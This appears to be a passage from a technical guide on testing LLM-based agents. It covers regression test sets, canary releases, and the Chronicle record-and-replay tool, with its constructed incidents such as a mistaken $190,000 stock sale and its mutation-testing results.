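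The set should include the prompts most likely to expose a suspected fault. In *Regression*, a developer reports that GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote its opening reply twice. This happened in about 12 percent of openings in the live product but in up to 87 percent with certain prompts. The higher rate meant that 30 runs per model were enough for a comparison. The developer could also see the fault in the billed token counts, which were about 77 to 93 for normal openings and 130 to 258 for doubled ones.

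When the team changes a prompt or moves to a new model, it can use a canary release, which sends a small share of real requests to the new version first. This limits the harm but slows detection. If a service handles 10,000 requests a day and sends 5 percent to the new version, detecting a fall in the success rate from 90 to 88 percent takes about 2,200 requests on that version, or more than four days. The team also has to find out which answers were right. If the provider changes something that makes both versions worse, comparing them won't reveal the decline, so the team still needs to monitor its overall success rate.

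### Replaying a recorded failure

A team that has found a failure can't always test a repair by rerunning the agent, because the mistake may not recur. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records an agent's run and replays it with stored answers.

The developer marks each point where the agent calls a model, uses a tool or chooses its next step, and Chronicle saves the input and output there. In a full replay, every marked point returns its stored output, so the run repeats without a model call. In a "cut-point" replay, the developer chooses some points to run again with new code, and the rest return their stored output.

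In one test case, a customer asks an agent to sell about $1,000 of stock. The model passes on the number 1,000, the trading tool treats it as a number of shares, and the agent sells about $190,000 worth. The fix limits the value of a trade. To test it, Chronicle runs the new trading tool on the model's original mistaken request, which the tool should refuse.

Chawla and Koul built six such incidents, including a refund equal to the order number and the deletion of a production file. The tests failed on all six faulty programs, and passed on all six repaired ones and on harmless edits. A full replay gave identical results 20 times. They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as reversing a comparison, to check whether the tests would detect them. The tests caught 51. Another 110 had no effect on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them,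 and the other 31 altered only details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the undetected changes allowed the recorded unsafe action. A version of the tests that replaced both the model and the tools with stored outputs caught none of the changes, because the changed code never ran.

These results show that the mechanism works, but not how many real faults it would find. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, and used a simulated model that always gave the same answer. Each incident had only three steps and one recorded input. A repair that stops a trade of 1,000 shares might still allow one of 900, so a team should add nearby cases by hand.

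### What stored answers cannot show

A stored answer is one draw from p(y | x) for the old model and input. If the team changes the model or the prompt, the distribution changes, and the stored answer no longer shows what the agent would do. Replaying stored answers also could not have detected the faults of August 2025, because it does not call the live model.

The same problem can arise when only a tool changes. After the trading tool refuses the order, the agent has to tell the customer. The stored message was written for a completed sale, so the test has to call the model again or stop before the message. Chawla and Koul called the model again, which was free and repeatable because their model was simulated. Calling a real model would cost money, and its output would vary.

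To find out how a new model behaves, a team has to run it many times in a test environment where it can take actions that aren't in the recording. Recorded requests are still useful as inputs if the team keeps the failures as well as the successes. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of success on every request, and the team has recorded 1,000 requests, of which 900 succeeded. If the team reruns only those 900, about 810 will succeed, so the success rate will seem to have fallen from 100 to 90 percent although nothing has changed. Rerunning all 1,000 would again produce about 900 successes.
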